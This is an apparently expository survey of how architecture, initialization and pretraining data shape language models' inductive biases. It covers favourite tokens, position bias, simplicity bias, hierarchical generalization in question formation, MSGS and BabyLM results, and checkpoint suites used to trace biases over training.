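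In a GPT-2 with 1.2 billion parameters, the favourite token ranked first for about 4 to 10% of the sequences, and its share grew with sequence length. The effect was far weaker in a small version of Llama 2, where the favourite ranked first at most nine times in 10,000. The favourite depends on the seed. With one seed, the large GPT-2 favoured the same token at every sequence length, and with another it favoured a different token.

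### Where the favourite token comes from

Each transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a small network called an MLP then processes each position separately. The MLP contains a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After ReLU no vector has a negative entry, so vectors that used to point in unrelated directions now point partly the same way. For two independent standard normal numbers $u$ and $v$, the expected similarity is

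$$\frac{E[\mathrm{ReLU}(u)]\;E[\mathrm{ReLU}(v)]}{E[\mathrm{ReLU}(u)^2]} = \frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32$$

on a scale where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. A second MLP raises it to 0.49, and in this simplified network it approaches 1 as the layers accumulate. The function tanh is symmetric around zero, so its positive and negative outputs cancel and the similarity stays at 0.

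Attention strengthens the effect because, before training, it gives nearly equal weight to every token it can reach. It therefore mostly averages their vectors, which keeps what they share and cancels much of the rest. If the shared part makes up $1/\pi$ of each vector's squared length, averaging $T$ vectors raises the similarity to $T/(T+\pi-1)$, or 0.98 for 128 tokens. The effect is weaker in the complete 12-layer network, whose final vectors for different random sequences had an average similarity of 0.46, compared with 0.25 for a network of MLPs alone and nearly zero for attention alone.

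A language model scores each candidate token by comparing the final vector with the token's own vector. If the final vectors all point in a similar direction, the token whose vector is nearest to that direction repeatedly scores highest. In 76 of 100 untrained networks, this was the token predicted most often.

A faint trace of the starting weights survives training. After about 10 billion tokens of web text, a network's internal activations still correlated slightly more with those of its own untrained version than with those of an unrelated one, though the two ranges overlapped. Pooling many such correlations was enough to match four trained networks to their own starting weights, even though all four had trained on the same text in the same order. This may be useful for tracing a model's ancestry. The trace is unlikely to be the source of the feature biases in the previous section, because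 it differs from seed to seed, while the features ranked almost identically in Qwen, Llama and OLMo.

### Why the start and the end count for more

The architecture also makes some positions in a text more influential than others, whatever the random seed. Causal masking allows each token to attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and an untrained network spreads attention about evenly across them. The first token therefore attends only to itself, the second gives about half its attention to each of the first two tokens, and the third gives about a third to each of the first three.

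In a text of three tokens, all three contribute equally to the last token's vector after one layer. In the second layer, the last token's vector becomes an average of the first layer's three vectors, all of which include the first token. The first token's share is therefore $\frac13(1+\frac12+\frac13)$, or 61%. The second token is missing from the first of those vectors and gets 28%, and the last token gets 11%. Each further layer shifts more influence toward the beginning.

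Residual connections have the opposite effect. They add a layer's input to its output, so part of each token's vector passes through the layer unchanged. If attention and the residual connection each supply half of the result, the three tokens' shares after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle token now has the least influence.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the general profile. Let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the text, $H$ the number of layers and $\alpha$ the share that attention supplies in each layer. The influence on the last token is then

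$$\rho(x) = (1-\alpha)^H\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}$$

The first term is a spike at the last token, produced by the signal that passes through every layer by the residual connections alone. In the sum, $r$ is the number of layers in which a signal travels through attention, and the logarithm makes the terms with $r$ above 1 grow towards the start of the text. With 24 layers, $\alpha = 0.1$ and 2,048 tokens, the last token has 8% of the influence, roughly 350 times as much as a token halfway through.

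Chowdhury calls the middle a "dead zone" whose influence shrinks factorially with depth. That rate holds for a network without residual connections, where only the term $r = H$ remains. Residual connections give the middle considerably more influence because they let some signals use attention in just one or two layers.

The formula fits real untrained networks well. Chowdhury measured how much a small change at each position would alter the final vector of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B, and found a rank correlation of 0.99 with the formula's predictions. Removing the model's positional encoding, which marks each token's position, barely changed these measurements. This encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares, which does not change how well random vectors match on average.

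The U-shape remained after pretraining and became deeper. The peak was about 1,000 times as high as the lowest point, compared with about 100 times before training. Training must have added this depth, perhaps because the next word usually depends most on the words just before it. Pretraining also spread the influence of the last token over the final 10 to 15% of the text and added sharp spikes where one document ended and another began. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the final U-shape the network kept from its initial state and how much it would have learned anyway.

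Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested a similar theory on pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They predicted each model's profile from its depth, its mask, its positional encoding and the balance between attention and residual connections in each layer. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between predicted and measured profiles was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match. An attention-only theory, in which all influence eventually collapses onto the first token, had a distance of 0.62. But they measured the balance between attention and residual connections in the trained models, so the predictions partly depend on training.

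*Transformers Are Born Biased* provides more direct evidence that the architecture shapes trained models. Many attention heads in trained models give much of their attention to the first token regardless of what it is, a pattern called an attention sink. At initialization the first token stands out because attention averages each later token with the ones before it, and the average of $i$ independent vectors has only $1/i$ of their variance. A small Llama model trained on web text with attention's output rescaled to cancel this difference developed almost no attention sinks and predicted text about as well as the original design. Because the rescaling stayed in place throughout training, the result is evidence about the design in general, not specifically about its state before training.

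A token's influence on the output also differs from the model's ability to use the information in it. Language models often answer less accurately when the relevant passage is in the middle of a long prompt, a problem known as "lost in the middle", and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open how their profiles relate to it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which developed the attention-only theory, also reports an experiment in which small networks were trained to retrieve a label from a list of eight labelled items. When the right item was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the networks still favoured early items, and deeper networks did so more. In this experiment, the architecture supplied the preference for early items, but accuracy followed a U-shape only when the training data had placed the answers at the two ends of the list.

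Position bias can affect which of two features a model relies on if the features occur in different parts of a text. It might favour a rule about the opening word over a rule about a word in the middle. It would not lead a model to sort reviews by sentiment instead of topic when both are expressed throughout the text.

### Random networks and simple functions

A bias towards simple rules could affect which rule a network learns in many more cases. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks have this bias before training. They gave small networks random weights, ran each one on a regular grid of inputs, and measured how rapidly the output varied and how compressible it was. ReLU networks almost always computed smooth, compressible functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. These networks can represent complicated functions, but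 only with precisely adjusted weights that random sampling is unlikely to produce.

The bias towards simple functions depends on the network's components. ReLU and similar activation functions, small weights, layer normalization (which rescales a layer's activations) and residual connections strengthen it. Depth, large weights and multiplication between activations (as in attention) push towards complexity, while width has no effect. With tanh or sine in place of ReLU, the functions became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless.

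They also showed that such a bias can determine which feature a trained network uses. In one experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit next to a coloured band, and both the digit and the colour predicted the label in the training data. Networks that computed simple functions before training relied on the colour after training. Multiplying the inputs to the nonlinear function by a larger constant made the untrained networks' functions more complex, and the trained networks then learned the digit better. When the constant was too large, accuracy on the digit fell again.

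Transformers seem to have this bias too. Untrained GPT-2 networks, each given one random token to start, generated sequences that were more compressible than random ones. The sequences were simpler with ReLU activations and more complex with tanh or sine. The favourite-token effect may explain some of this, since a network that keeps returning to the same tokens generates repetitive text. Symmetric activation functions such as tanh also weaken that effect.

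An architecture's bias toward simple functions doesn't by itself determine how it ranks features, because what counts as simple depends on the input. A network that reads tokens can tell Spanish from English with a fairly simple function. Separating lies from true statements is very hard for a network that has no information about the world, but it may become a simple function of the activations once pretraining has built a suitable representation. The bias toward simplicity could therefore stay the same throughout pretraining while the features it favours change.

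### Moving the main verb or the first verb

To compare the architecture's contribution with that of pretraining, researchers need a task that a network can learn from scratch. English question formation is the standard choice. "The dog has slept" becomes "Has the dog slept?", and either of two rules could explain the change. One moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, which requires some grasp of how words group into clauses. The other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Both rules also give the same question for "The dog has seen the cat that hasn't eaten", because the main clause's auxiliary still comes first.

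The main-verb rule turns "The dog that hasn't eaten has slept" into the question "Has the dog that hasn't eaten slept?" by moving "has" to the front. The first-verb rule moves "hasn't" instead, which gives the ungrammatical "Hasn't the dog that eaten has slept?" The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear examples that distinguish the two rules but still learn the main-verb rule, so they must have an innate bias towards hierarchical rules, which depend on sentence structure rather than word order.

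McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks on sentences that fit both rules, then counted how often each network began a revealing question with the main auxiliary. They trained 100 copies of each combination of three types of recurrent unit and three attention settings. The median score for LSTMs was between 1 and 5%, so they nearly always followed the first-verb rule. GRUs, a closely related design, scored 1% without attention, 17% with attention based on the words' content and 78% with attention based only on their location. One simpler design had a median of 64%, with individual copies ranging from 17 to 90%.

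A model could score high on this task without having a general bias for hierarchy. McCoy and colleagues also tested models on changing past-tense sentences to the present tense, where the verb could agree with either its subject or the nearest noun. Every ordinary recurrent design almost always made the verb agree with the nearest noun. Only one design followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks, scoring 99% and 94%. It processed each sentence along its correct grammatical tree, which the experimenters supplied. With incorrect trees, its scores dropped to 5% and 7%.

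When the training data included examples that distinguished the two rules, both the GRUs and the tree networks always chose the correct first word, whichever rule the examples supported. The low scores on ambiguous data therefore reflect a preference, not an inability to carry out the main-verb rule.

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) found that transformers trained from scratch to turn one sentence into another usually follow the linear rule as well.

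### The same test after pretraining

Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, ran this kind of test on pretrained transformers. They fine-tuned T5 and BART, which were pretrained on English text, and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART. For comparison, they trained one-layer LSTMs and transformers from scratch. They tested the models on forming questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones. For the passive, the hierarchical rule moves the object to the front, while the linear rule moves the second noun phrase. "The dog near the cats chased a bird" should become "A bird was chased by the dog near the cats", but the linear rule puts "the cats" first.

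All the models learned to transform new sentences of familiar kinds, with at least 93% of outputs entirely correct. The table shows how often they moved the right auxiliary or noun in sentences where the rules give different results.

| Model | Pretrained | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
| Transformer | No | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
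| T5 | Yes | 87% | – | 100% | – |
| mT5 | Yes | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BART | Yes | 96% | – | 100% | – |
| mBART | Yes | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

When the unpretrained models did not follow the hierarchical rule, they almost always followed the linear one. The pretrained models mostly followed the hierarchical rule, although mBART's accuracy on English questions fluctuated during fine-tuning and at times exceeded 90%.

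The pretrained models were also much larger than the others, so Mueller and colleagues replaced their weights with random ones and trained them on the same tasks for up to 500 epochs (passes through the data). The randomized mT5 never scored above 50% on English questions or 25% on English passives. The randomized models consistently followed neither the hierarchical rule nor the linear one, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that networks of this size need far more examples to learn any stable rule. The control is good evidence that size and depth alone do not create a hierarchical bias, but weak evidence about which rule the architecture would learn with enough data.

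mT5 is unlikely to have learned the question transformation from direct examples in its pretraining text. Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million English sentences from mT5's corpus for statements next to their matching questions. They found 13 such pairs, all of which fitted both rules. From these counts, they estimated that all of mT5's English pretraining text might have included about two pairs that distinguish the rules.

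The corpus contained plenty of complex sentences and correctly formed questions, and the models might have been imitating them. Mueller and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the models made grammatical errors such as leaving a copy of the moved verb in its original place. When the researchers fine-tuned mT5 on English questions only, it also moved the right auxiliary in German sentences, often with this same error. It seems to have learned an operation on sentence structure that works in both languages.

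Not every kind of text has this effect. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), networks learned to predict words in child-directed speech before learning to form questions. The word-prediction training modestly increased hierarchical behaviour in LSTMs and reduced it in transformers. The corpus may have been too small, or the wrong kind of text.

### Hierarchical rules without pretraining

Some networks reach the hierarchical rule without any pretraining. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, added a stack to recurrent networks and transformers. A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits nested clauses. A network can store the subject, process the interrupting clause and then retrieve the subject. Training supplied no grammatical trees and no instructions for when to use the stack.

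Several of the networks clearly preferred the main-verb rule, and transformers did best with a type of stack that tracks many possible analyses of a sentence at once. In one case, the networks produced the entire question correctly 32% of the time on average, compared with a typical 0% in earlier work. An architecture can therefore supply a hierarchical bias, but T5 and GPT-style models have no such stack, so a stack cannot be the source of their preference.

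The training objective matters too, even for ordinary transformers. In most of the earlier experiments, the network was given a sentence and trained only to produce the correct output. With a language-modelling objective, it is also trained to predict every word of the input. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compared several objectives on five tasks, using transformers trained from scratch, and only language modelling led to consistently high hierarchical accuracy on all five. A GRU showed the same contrast on question formation, so the effect is not limited to transformers.

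One plausible reason is that language modelling turns the task's own sentences into a small corpus. The examples of question formation are ambiguous, but the training data also include statements that the network only has to repeat, such as "my zebras by the yak do read". To predict "do", the network has to connect the verb with "zebras" and ignore the nearer noun, "yak". A network that only copies the sentence doesn't have to learn this.

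*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) builds on the idea that the other sentences in the training data influence which rule a network applies to questions. In its experiments, the question examples always fitted both rules, while the experimenters varied the proportion of other sentences that encourage one rule or the other. They trained each small transformer 80 times, with different seeds. The results fell into two groups instead of clustering around an average, so the seed could determine which rule a network learned even when the design and data were the same.

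Training for longer can have a similar effect. DuSell and Cotterell cite three studies in which networks generalized hierarchically after training continued long past the point where accuracy on ordinary validation examples stopped improving. Unlike the linear model of the previous section, which stopped changing once its error on ambiguous data reached zero, deep networks evidently can keep changing the rule they use after they fit the training examples. A control trained only until it performs well on the training task may therefore underestimate what the network would learn without pretraining.

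### What the corpus has to explain

The architecture can explain the existence of a favourite token, a general bias towards simple functions, and much of the influence of early and late positions. It does not explain why T5 and mT5 moved the main auxiliary while the small transformers moved the first one. The small transformers fitted the same ambiguous examples, and the randomized versions of the large models had the same design. Pretraining is the best explanation, though the size of its effect is uncertain because the unpretrained networks might have done better with more training or a different objective.

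This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text's content, because pretraining gave T5 many more optimizer steps and a different objective as well as a great deal of English. Some experiments test that effect by replacing the natural text with artificial languages. Transformer, Mamba and RWKV models have different designs but go through similar learning phases, which also suggests that the details of the architecture are not decisive.

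For features such as sentiment or lying, an unpretrained control is of little use. A network that has never processed English probably could not learn from a few reviews what makes a review positive, so if it relied on some other feature, that would not show a preference. A fairer comparison would use models that all represent the feature but learned it from different amounts or kinds of text.

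## Models pretrained on different amounts of text

In 2020, Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with RoBERTa-base, the public version of the model, whose corpus they estimate at about 30 billion words. The models' bias towards linguistic features grew stronger with more pretraining text.

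### Twenty ambiguous tasks

The test material is a dataset called MSGS (the Mixed Signals Generalization Set), which pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. The linguistic features are whether a sentence has an irregular past-tense verb, whether it has an adjective, whether its main verb ends in "-ing", and whether it is a control construction, such as "Sue is eager to sleep". ("Sue is likely to sleep" looks the same but isn't a control construction, because "likely" describes the whole event, while "eager" describes Sue.) The surface features are whether the sentence begins with "the", contains "the", has "the" before "a", exceeds a certain length, or appears in title case.

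One task pairs a linguistic rule, whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with whether the sentence contains "the". A typical training sentence labeled 1 is "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase". Its main verb is "hating", and it contains "the". The matching sentence labeled 0 is "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase". It has no "the", and its only "-ing" verb is in a subordinate clause, so a model cannot learn the linguistic rule just by looking for "-ing".

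The two rules give opposite labels to the test sentences. "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children" has an "-ing" main verb but no "the", so its label is 1 under the linguistic rule and 0 under the surface rule. The labels are reversed for "These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children". The test sentences also have a different structure from the training sentences, so a model cannot succeed by memorizing a template.

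There are also nine control tasks, one for each feature. Each ambiguous task has four versions with different shares of counterexamples. Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned all 13 models on every task at three learning rates, for a total of 13 × 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 3,471 runs.

### The linguistic bias score

The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between a model's answers and the labels that the linguistic rule gives to the test sentences. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of test sentences with linguistic label $i$ and model answer $j$. The score is

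$$\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

Suppose a test has 50 sentences with each label, and the model follows the linguistic rule on 40 of each. The numerator is 40 × 40 − 10 × 10 = 1,500 and the denominator is 50 × 50 = 2,500, so the score is 0.6. When the test is balanced and the model follows the linguistic rule equally often for both labels, as here, a model that follows it on a share $p$ of the sentences scores $2p-1$. A model that follows the rule on 50% of the sentences therefore scores 0, and one that follows it on 20% scores −0.6.

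A score near 0 is harder to interpret. The model may be guessing, or it may apply each rule to half of the sentences. An average near 0 over many runs may also combine some runs close to +1 with others close to −1, so the distribution of scores matters as well as the average.

### Representing early, preferring late

Most models, including those pretrained on only 1 million words, did almost perfectly on most controls. The exceptions were the adjective and control-construction tasks, on which models pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly. To avoid mistaking inability for preference, Warstadt and colleagues excluded a result from the main analysis if the same model, at the same learning rate, had scored below 0.7 on a relevant control.

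On the fully ambiguous tasks, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base followed the linguistic feature with any regularity, and it still often followed the surface one.

The models that prefer surface features differ from one another in the versions with counterexamples. For these versions, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training examples (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with sentences that fit only the linguistic rule, a method they call inoculation. The table shows where models began to favor the linguistic rule overall.

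| Pretraining text | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | more than 1% |
| 10 million words | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion words | around the switching point with none |

Results differed considerably between tasks. When a rule based on irregular verbs competed with one based on title case, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 counterexamples to adopt the verb rule reliably, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. With enough counterexamples, the 1-million-word models stopped following title case, but they never adopted the verb rule.

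The models' strongest surface preference was for title case, followed by the presence and position of "the". Sentence length had little influence, and most models chose the linguistic feature over it even without counterexamples. The smaller models therefore had no general preference for surface features. RoBERTa-base differed from them most clearly on the presence of "the", which it usually ignored even when that feature predicted every label.

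Warstadt and colleagues conclude that pretraining contributes to a linguistic bias mainly by teaching a model which features matter, since even models with little pretraining can extract the features. However, passing a control doesn't show how easily a model extracts a feature. A model pretrained on 30 billion words may identify the main verb much more easily than one pretrained on 10 million, even if both pass. Lovering and colleagues found that relative extractability predicts which feature a model uses, so the growing preference could partly reflect linguistic features becoming easier to extract. Measuring extractability in all 13 models would show whether the preference still grows after accounting for it.

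### Text, training steps and model size

The comparison between 1 billion and 30 billion words matters most for the conclusion but is the least controlled. RoBERTa-base, the 30-billion-word model, was trained on news, web pages and stories as well as Wikipedia and books, and with far more computation. It is also the only model trained on that much text, while there are three for every other amount. No model was trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, so the linguistic bias could have appeared at any point between them, gradually or suddenly.

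The comparison between 100 million and 1 billion words is better controlled. All six models have the same architecture, and two of the three for each corpus size had the same batch size and maximum number of training steps. The models trained on the larger corpus had a stronger linguistic bias, which suggests that the amount of text matters and not just the number of steps. The evidence is not conclusive, because the published results combine the three models for each corpus size. The third 1-billion-word model used batches eight times as large as its 100-million-word counterpart's, and some runs may have stopped before the maximum. The 1-million-word models had 6 layers instead of 12 and about a third as many parameters, so their stronger surface bias may be partly due to their smaller size.

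Models trained separately on different amounts of text also differ in training from checkpoints of a single run. A model limited to 10 million words is trained on them many times, and its learning rate falls toward the end of training. After the first 10 million words of a 30-billion-word run, a model has been trained on most of that text only once, and its learning rate is still high. The two models may therefore have different biases, so studying the intermediate stages of a long run requires checkpoints from that run.

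### The same tasks in the BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge is a competition to train language models on at most 10 or 100 million words, roughly the amount a child encounters. The first challenge, in 2023, included six of the ambiguous MSGS tasks, which paired three linguistic features with either the presence of "the" or the order of "the" and "a". The organizers removed sentences with words that were rare in the small corpus, so *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) warns against comparing the scores with earlier ones. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) notes that the training data also contained no counterexamples. The scores therefore show which rule a model followed, but not how many counterexamples would have made it follow the other.

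*Not all layers are equally as important* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2023) reports scores averaged over several fine-tuning runs for five model designs. The last two are LTG-BERT, a transformer optimized for small corpora, and the paper's own ELC-BERT, in which each layer uses learned weights to combine the outputs of all earlier layers.

| Design | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
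| OPT | −0.64 | −0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| T5 | −0.68 | −0.57 |
| LTG-BERT | −0.43 | −0.42 |
| ELC-BERT | −0.45 | −0.26 |

All the averages are negative, which fits the earlier finding that models trained on this little text prefer surface features. Training on ten times as much text raised every score, but two of them by only 0.01. At 100 million words, the gap between RoBERTa and LTG-BERT was larger than the effect of the extra text on any single design. Training length, as well as architecture, may explain the gap, because teams could train for as long as they liked. The winning ELC-BERT model went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, while the organizers' baselines did so 20 times.

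The results also varied greatly between fine-tuning runs, so a single run can be very misleading about a model's bias. On the task where the main verb competed with the presence of "the", ELC-BERT's average score at 100 million words was −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.88. Some runs must have strongly favored the verb and others the word "the". The model's official score on the same task is 0.71.

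This uncertainty also affects the most surprising official result. Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens, averaged −0.24 on the six tasks, compared with 0.10 for ELC-BERT and −0.37 for RoBERTa-base. The challenge's main results list positive MSGS scores for Llama 2 and RoBERTa-base, apparently because they include the control tasks in the average. Llama 2 scored 0.93 when the control construction competed with the presence of "the", but −0.96 when the main verb competed with the order of "the" and "a". So a vast corpus does not produce a linguistic bias on every task. The average also depends partly on the selection of tasks, which excludes sentence length, a feature over which even small models in the 2020 study preferred the linguistic features.

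The model Contextualizer had the highest average, 0.24. Its training data combined pieces of a 100-million-word corpus in 40 different ways, which gave it as many training samples as a corpus of 4 billion words would. If the result holds over repeated runs, it would suggest that a model can acquire a linguistic bias from more varied combinations of the same text as well as from new text.

Later challenges provide less evidence about these biases. The text tasks listed in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) don't include MSGS, and neither does the official 2026 set described in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026).

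### Deeper models and simpler text

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, varied the amount and kind of pretraining text and the model's shape. They tested for a hierarchical bias with the question and passive tasks from the earlier comparison of pretrained and unpretrained models.

Mueller and Linzen first tested public versions of T5 that had all learned from about 34 billion words of web text. Models with more parameters tended to be more hierarchical, especially when the extra parameters came from more layers. In a regression of accuracy on the number of parameters, the slope was 0.70 for parameters added through more layers, 0.25 for wider MLPs and 0.13 for longer activation vectors. One version with few layers had more parameters than a narrow, deep one, but did no better on questions and clearly worse on passives. Mueller and Linzen suggest that successive layers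 can represent larger and larger parts of a sentence, which would make nested structure easier to handle.

They then pretrained their own models with a T5 design. After 5 million words of child-directed speech, a model with eight layers in each half moved the correct auxiliary in 73% of the revealing sentences. The same design reached 67% with 100 million words of web text and 27% with 100 million words of Wikipedia. It needed 1 billion words of Wikipedia to pass 50%, but only 100 million words of Simple Wikipedia, which has shorter sentences and a smaller vocabulary. The amount of text needed for a hierarchical bias thus varied up to 200-fold with the kind of text.

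With child-directed speech, accuracy again rose with depth, from 49% with two layers to 73% with eight, then fell slightly to 70% with 16. More text did not always help. With eight layers, accuracy was 46% after pretraining on 10 million words of Wikipedia but 27% after 100 million. Each of these figures comes from a single pretraining run, fine-tuned five times, so some of the drop may be due to chance. Adding the child-directed speech to the 100 million words of Wikipedia or web text did not improve accuracy.

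On passives, the model already moved the right noun 99% of the time after pretraining on child-directed speech, and 98% after pretraining on 100 million words of Wikipedia. A model can therefore have a strong hierarchical bias on one task and mostly follow the linear rule on another, so the amount of text needed for a hierarchical bias to appear depends on the task.

Evidence for the advantage of child-directed speech is mixed. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on child-directed language did worse in most cases than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, pretraining on child-directed speech made transformers less hierarchical on questions. Mueller and Linzen's success with 5 million words makes it less likely that this failure was due only to a lack of text.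 Their models also had a different design and were trained to fill in missing passages rather than predict the next word. Mueller and Linzen caution that their results cover only T5-style models, English and two tasks.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) treats language models' need for large amounts of text as evidence that they lack human-like inductive biases. Mueller and Linzen's result weakens this argument in the case of question formation, but their models still needed 100,000 fine-tuning examples to learn the task.

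### Recent estimates of the data needed

In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style transformers on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words, mostly speech at the three smaller sizes and simple written texts at the largest. They then tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one, without fine-tuning it on ambiguous examples. This measures what the model learned from its corpus, not how it would generalize from a new task.

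Increasing the pretraining text from 10 million to 100 million words improved accuracy on some constructions but not others. Accuracy rose from 53% to 73% on reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy said the girl likes herself" versus "himself", and from 68% to 82% on limits to where a question word can come from. On question formation it was 55% and then 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The original GPT-2, pretrained on 40 gigabytes of text, reached 79% on question formation. By the conversion that Warstadt and colleagues used for RoBERTa-base, 40 gigabytes is about 7 or 8 billion words. That falls between the amounts their study tested, though their study used a different test.

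In Yang and colleagues' experiments, transformers trained on Wikipedia had 59 to 61% accuracy on questions at every size, compared with 52 to 55% for those trained on the child-oriented mixture. These results contradict the paper's claim that child-directed data gives an advantage on questions.

They also removed the sentences that directly supported the correct rules for questions and reflexives. This had no consistent effect. With 50 million words, accuracy on questions was 53.8% without the direct evidence and 54.1% with it. Only about 0.2% of the original sentences directly supported the rule for questions, and about 0.07% supported the rule for reflexives, so the experiment provides little information about what a large amount of such evidence would do.

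*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) also found only a modest effect from a much larger amount of evidence. It trained GPT-2-style models on two English corpora in succession, each with 50 million tokens. The second corpus was always ambiguous about whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. The models preferred the correct verb in 56.0% of test pairs when the first corpus was ambiguous too, and in 61.5% when half of its sentences provided evidence for the hierarchical rule, agreement with the subject. By comparison, counterexamples making up 1% of the fine-tuning data were enough to change which rule most RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million words adopted. One likely reason for the difference is that every label in fine-tuning depends on the rule, while verb agreement is only a small part of predicting text.

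A linguistic bias may not develop steadily as the amount of pretraining text grows, either. In *CxMP* (2026), a test of how models understand grammatical constructions, models trained on child-sized corpora scored near chance on many constructions. Mid-sized models did better, but their scores varied considerably between versions of the same construction, which suggests that they relied on shallow cues. The largest models' scores varied less. A bias towards surface features might therefore grow before it shrinks, because a model has to learn a cue before it can rely on it.

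## How a bias is traced across checkpoints

To trace a bias through a training run, researchers need many checkpoints from that run, and few developers release them. The table lists the main open checkpoint suites (M, B and T stand for million, billion and trillion).

| Suite | Parameters | Pretraining text | Released checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | 300B tokens | 154 per model |
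| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M | 300B tokens | 154 per run, ten seeds per size |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | up to 6T tokens | every 1,000 steps in an early run of the 1B model |
| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B | up to 5.9T tokens | about every 4B tokens (7B model) |
| Apertus | 8B and 70B | 15T tokens | about every 210B tokens (8B model) |

The research group EleutherAI trained all ten Pythia models on the same English corpus. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new runs for each of the five smallest sizes. Every run has checkpoints at step 0 (the untrained network), at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens.

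The Allen Institute for AI's first OLMo release, described in *OLMo* (2024), included more than 500 checkpoints and tools that show which text the model processed at each step. If a preference changes between two checkpoints, a researcher can look up the documents the model processed between them. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a similarly open release of larger models, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the exact training tokens and all the checkpoints. The Swiss *Apertus* (2025) provides scripts that rebuild its corpus, which covers 1,811 languages. Its successor, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), comes with only the "major" intermediate checkpoints.

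### Why spacing matters

Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, form after about 64 million to 3 billion tokens of training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses Pythia to study them because the first trained checkpoint of some OLMo runs comes after 4 billion tokens. A preference learned from the first billion tokens would already be present in that checkpoint. Without a checkpoint of the untrained network, a researcher could mistake that preference for a product of the architecture.

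*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports even coarser spacing for Apertus 8B, with about 210 billion tokens between checkpoints. A Pythia model completes 70% of its training in that many tokens. OLMo 2 1B's developers later released a separate early run with 37 checkpoints covering the first 76 billion tokens, but the first trained checkpoint still comes after 2 billion. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses this run to find when probes first succeed.

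Late checkpoints can also mislead because the training data may change between them. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) notes that Apertus 8B's mixture of training text changed after 7, 12 and 13.5 trillion tokens. If a bias shifts at one of these points, the new mixture may be the cause rather than the additional training. The same problem arises when Olmo 3 moves from pretraining to midtraining, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected text.

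### Four ways to read a bias

Researchers can compare the probabilities a checkpoint assigns to paired sentences, give it ambiguous prompts, fine-tune it on ambiguous data or train probes on its activations. These methods differ in what the checkpoint must already be able to do.

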